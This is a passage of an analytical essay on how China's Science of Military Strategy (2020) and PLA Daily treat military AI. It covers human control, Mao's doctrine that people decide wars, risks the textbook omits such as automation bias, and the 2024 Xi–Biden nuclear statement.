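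China has been more definite about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. That agrees with what Yuan and colleagues had proposed for the strategic level. China has continued to avoid detailed commitments on conventional weapons. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, but China and the United States did not.

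Because of the American refusal, the difference between the two countries' international commitments is smaller than Mayer suggests. He writes that Washington holds to "responsible AI" while Beijing faces fewer limits and can deploy riskier systems sooner. China's narrow definition does leave the PLA a great deal of room. The textbook sets no rule for autonomous weapons, but that is not evidence that the PLA has none.

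### What the PLA has shown since 2020

The political demand for such systems has become more explicit. At the party congress of October 2022, Xi called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". The phrase combines two of the properties that Section 6 conflates. The navy's official newspaper then ran a series explaining intelligent warfare to naval personnel. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College has been translating the series (CMSI, 2024).

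The PLA displayed large uncrewed submarines, ground robots and jet-powered combat drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Two months later the air force released a video of a GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The pairing resembles the arrangement CSBA found in Chinese theory, in which a crewed "mothership" directs autonomous drones in battle. The PLA's request for software to control many airborne assets at once also suggests interest in this arrangement.

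The hardware therefore fits the forecast on page 176 fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence about autonomy. A drone flying in formation with a fighter looks the same whether it is following a preset route, responding to the fighter pilot's commands or choosing its own manoeuvres. Nothing visible on a parade vehicle shows whether its weapon needs human approval to fire.

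## Whether people remain decisive, and the risks of relying on machines

The forecast that intelligent systems will become the dominant force on the battlefield is hard to reconcile with the PLA's best-known doctrine, which holds that people, not weapons, decide wars. Mao Zedong formulated the doctrine when his army had few modern weapons.

### Mao on people and weapons

Mao gave the lectures "On Protracted War" in May and June 1938 at Yan'an, the communists' base in north-west China, less than a year after Japan's full-scale invasion. Japan had far more aircraft, tanks and guns. Some Chinese thought defeat was certain, while others hoped for a quick rescue. In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao recalled people who had expected the Soviet Union to send troops if China could fight on for only three months. He argued that China would win, but slowly, and attacked the view that better weapons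 decide everything. Weapons were important, he said, but "it is people, not things, that are decisive".

Mao accepted that material conditions, including weapons, limit what a commander can achieve, but argued that judgement, organization and effort determine the result within those limits. His strategy, People's War, was to mobilize a huge population and wear an invader down over years.

The doctrine is still official. In *People's war principle drives PLA development*, a China Daily article for the PLA's anniversary in August 2025, Zhang and Ma (2025) wrote that "people, not weapons, ultimately determine the outcome of war". They give the example of the North China plain, where soldiers and villagers without natural cover dug tunnels, laid mines and made hit-and-run attacks.

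The 2020 textbook refers to People's War on page 187 and describes war as "a confrontation between people" on page 268. Neither phrase ranks people above weapons, as Mao did. A battle between two fleets of drones could also be a confrontation between people, since people built the drones and sent them. The English wording also comes from the China Aerospace Studies Institute's automated translation. Attributing Mao's maxim to the 2020 edition would require citing a page that states it.

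### What "decisive" can mean

People could be decisive because they hold the authority to decide, because their skill and determination win wars, or because they do the fighting. An infantryman under orders fights with very little authority, and a general in a bunker can approve an attack by a hundred drones without doing any fighting.

The textbook fairly clearly supports human authority, since Chapter 13 has a commander make the decision with help from software. But this only establishes who gives the orders, and a side can still lose a war while its chain of command is intact.

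The writers also value skill. They want commanders to be alert and perceptive (pp. 280, 282), and they set out the qualities a joint commander should have (p. 278). Page 282 also calls for decision-support software, so the writers evidently did not expect the software to make insight unnecessary.

The best evidence on will is the new section on wartime political work (pp. 212–216). Wuthnow's comparison in China Brief lists "stimulating combat spirit" among the aims of this work. Science of Military Strategy also calls for a "new model" that combines political work with information and network operations, including more active use of WeChat and Weibo (p. 216). The same revision expanded the references to AI. The writers would have had less reason to add this section if they had expected machines to make morale irrelevant. But part of the section is meant to keep the party's organizations strong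 inside the army, which the party would want even if machines did all the fighting.

Some passages point the other way, such as the statement on page 266 that "technology determines tactics". The idea goes back to Friedrich Engels, who argued that better weapons and changes in the soldiers, not the inventiveness of great generals, had transformed warfare. A Chinese officer can therefore quote it without departing from Marxism. It is also compatible with Mao's views, since he never denied that weapons affect how armies fight.

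System confrontation is harder to reconcile with his doctrine. If the better-linked force wins, a brave and well-led brigade that has lost its links may contribute almost nothing.

### If machines do most of the fighting

If the forecast on page 176 came true, people would no longer be decisive as fighters. They could keep their authority, at least formally, but people who have no time to judge a recommendation, like the crew of the ship under missile attack, have little real control over it.

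Skill would still matter, but much of it would belong to different people. Suppose two sides each send a thousand drones to fight over a strait, and both sides' drones fail against new jamming. If one side's engineers correct the software overnight and the other's take a month, the battle would have been decided by people more than a hundred kilometres away.

Mao's doctrine could survive in that form, with programmers in place of guerrillas, but it would then rule out almost nothing. Every weapon has designers, so any victory by superior weapons would count as a victory by people, including the kind of victory that Mao said Japan could not win.

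Human will would probably matter less at the front, because drones do not panic. It would still matter among civilians, who may have to endure a blockade or keep factories running under bombardment. People's War could still apply to their efforts.

### The dangers that the book names

*Science of Military Strategy* (2020) warns of several dangers for an army that depends on networks and software. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the book.

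| Danger | Page | How it could affect an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic disruption | 268 | Jamming cuts the link between a drone and the command post, and the software continues to work from the last report it received |
| The weakest element of a system | 281 | If an order depends on five links that each work 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 77 per cent of the time |
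| Deception and misplaced trust in sources | 282, 286 | Inflatable decoys look like missile launchers to both the software and the officer who checks its pictures |
| Stale data | 339 | A planning tool sends tanks over a bridge that floods damaged last spring |
| Foreign control of core technology | 178–179 | A foreign government blocks the sale of the chips that the system needs |

Of the five warnings, only the one about foreign technology appears in the book's main discussion of military AI. It was topical in 2020 because the United States had restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei the year before. An officer reading the book would have to work out how the other four warnings apply to AI.

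In most of these cases, the problem comes from outside the software. An enemy jams or deceives it, a supplier withholds a part, or nobody updates the data. The remedies are familiar ones, such as spare links, better reconnaissance and Chinese-made chips, but they would not help with software that receives good data and still gets the answer wrong.

### The dangers that it leaves out

These warnings omit algorithmic error. A program that learned to recognize tanks from pictures taken in a desert may fail in snow, even if the new pictures are accurate and up to date. The warnings also omit opacity, which makes such errors hard to catch because software that has learned from examples usually cannot give a commander reasons he can check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice because it has usually been right, is also missing.

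In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, trusted it too much. Enemy deception or jamming played no part. Science of Military Strategy uses the record of American drones in Iraq to support its forecast about intelligent weapons, so its writers had reason to know of such cases.

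The advice on pages 282 and 286 could partly fill this gap, because an officer who has learned not to trust a source too readily might treat the software as one more source. But while an officer can check a scout's report against the radar, decision-support software may already have combined the two, leaving the officer with nothing independent to check its output against.

The passages on decision support also do not settle who is responsible for a mistake. If a commander approves a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher, the fault could lie with the commander, the officer who accepted the software into service or the engineers who trained it. An army that does not decide this beforehand will find it harder to learn from the accident, because each of these people has a reason to blame the others.

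The book may still mention one of these dangers somewhere in its 452 pages, but that would be of limited use to an officer if the pages recommending the software left it out. The omission is weak evidence of what the PLA as a whole believed, because writers in its newspaper discussed malfunctions and biased data.

### The deleted warning about "technology traps"

The editors of the 2020 edition removed a warning against foreign "technology traps" that had appeared in the 2017 edition. A technology trap is a line of research that a rival promotes to draw others into wasting money on it. The usual example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which many Chinese writers regard as a lure that helped exhaust the Soviet economy. Applied to AI, the warning would mean that the PLA should not copy an American programme just because the Pentagon had announced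 it.

The deletion fits the edition's greater enthusiasm for AI. The book uses American and Israeli drones as evidence of what China should expect, which is harder to do while suspecting that foreign programmes are meant to mislead China. The editors may also have come to worry more about losing access to foreign technology than about being misled by it, which would agree with pages 178–179.

Neither explanation has direct support. The postscript explains the revision without mentioning this change, and many of the other edits were minor, so the editors may just have been shortening a paragraph. The deletion also does not show that the PLA stopped worrying about unreliable machines, because the deleted warning was about wasted investment, and a weapon can be a technology trap even if it works perfectly.

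### What Chinese newspapers have printed since

*PLA Daily* has been much more explicit than the textbook about human control. On New Year's Eve 2024 it printed an article arguing that AI cannot replace human decision-makers. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), the article favoured having people plan and AI execute, on the grounds that algorithms work within fixed limits and seldom respond with originality. The argument about originality is weak, because AlphaGo, whose victory impressed the PLA in 2016, won one of its games with a move that astonished professional players. Taken literally, this division of labour would also give AI a smaller role in planning than Chapter 13 does.

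The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) also reports the article's claim that even autonomous missile defences typically leave final decisions to human operators, to ensure accountability. In 2019 the same newspaper printed Yuan Yun's proposal to give an intelligent system command authority in missile defence.

These articles reflect more than the opinions of individual officers. According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, the newspaper's editors check its contents against military and party positions, and most of its readers are serving soldiers and armed police.

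*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on *PLA Daily*'s position. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of key terms. Articles that gave a human commander the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of this increase reflects greater interest in AI generally. Articles that mentioned AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and those that linked it to command roughly tripled. The newspaper has therefore continued to insist on human authority, perhaps slightly more than before.

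The usual justification for keeping people decisive is that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This partly answers a question that the textbook leaves open. Holding the commander responsible is reasonable if he could have understood and rejected the software's advice, but if he had three seconds to decide and no explanation, blaming him mainly protects the people who designed and bought the system.

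Other official writing gives algorithms a larger role in victory. Chinascope, a website that summarizes Chinese media, describes a January 2026 *People's Daily* article that treats data, algorithms and networks as decisive factors in combat. Another article that month, also summarized by Chinascope, concludes that algorithms are becoming decisive in electronic warfare. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that in April, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to adopt AI faster and called the moment a "turning point".

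These articles are compatible with the ones on human control, because a commander can keep the final decision even if better algorithms determine who wins the war. But the articles conflict with Mao's claim about what produces victory, and insisting on a commander's authority does not resolve that conflict.

### False reports as training data

*PLA Daily* also discusses bad data in more depth than the textbook, which mentions stale data and deception. Lim found about 340 articles that linked AI to data quality or management. Their writers warned, for example, that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. They also described systems with "high score, low ability", which do well in tests because the tests resemble their narrow training data.

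The newspaper separately reports on officers who falsify information. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 condemned "fabricated training results", and the term for data fabrication appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Yet Lim found no article pointing out that an officer who exaggerates his unit's readiness for fear of a purge also corrupts the data that military AI depends on. A keyword search can miss an indirect remark, but Lim tried several wordings and found only mentions of civilian fraud, enemy manipulation and technical faults.

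This danger is greatest for software that helps senior commanders, because such software draws on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel. The danger is much smaller for a program that tracks submarines from sonar recordings. Officers may understand the problem, and Lim does not claim otherwise, but they may be unable to publish it because the explanation would lead back to Xi's purges.

The purges have also weakened the human side of command. By August 2026 the seven-member Central Military Commission had only two members left, Xi and a career disciplinary officer who had never commanded troops in the field. Human authority over AI is a less effective safeguard if the people who hold it lack the experience to recognize bad advice.

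### The nuclear statement of November 2024

China's clearest commitment to human control concerns nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden agreed in Peru, in a statement The Star also reports, that only people should decide whether to use them. The statement is limited to that decision, so both countries remain free to use AI for early warning, to analyse an opponent's movements or to prepare options for a strike.

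Those uses could still shape the decision. If warning software reported an attack and a human leader had ten minutes to respond, the leader would choose whether to launch, as the statement requires, but that choice would depend largely on whether the software was right.

It is uncertain whether the statement still holds. It was a political declaration by two leaders, not a treaty, and it included no way to check compliance. Biden left office two months later, and his successor is not legally bound by it. Xi remains in power, so the statement is better evidence of China's declared position than of a lasting agreement between the two countries.
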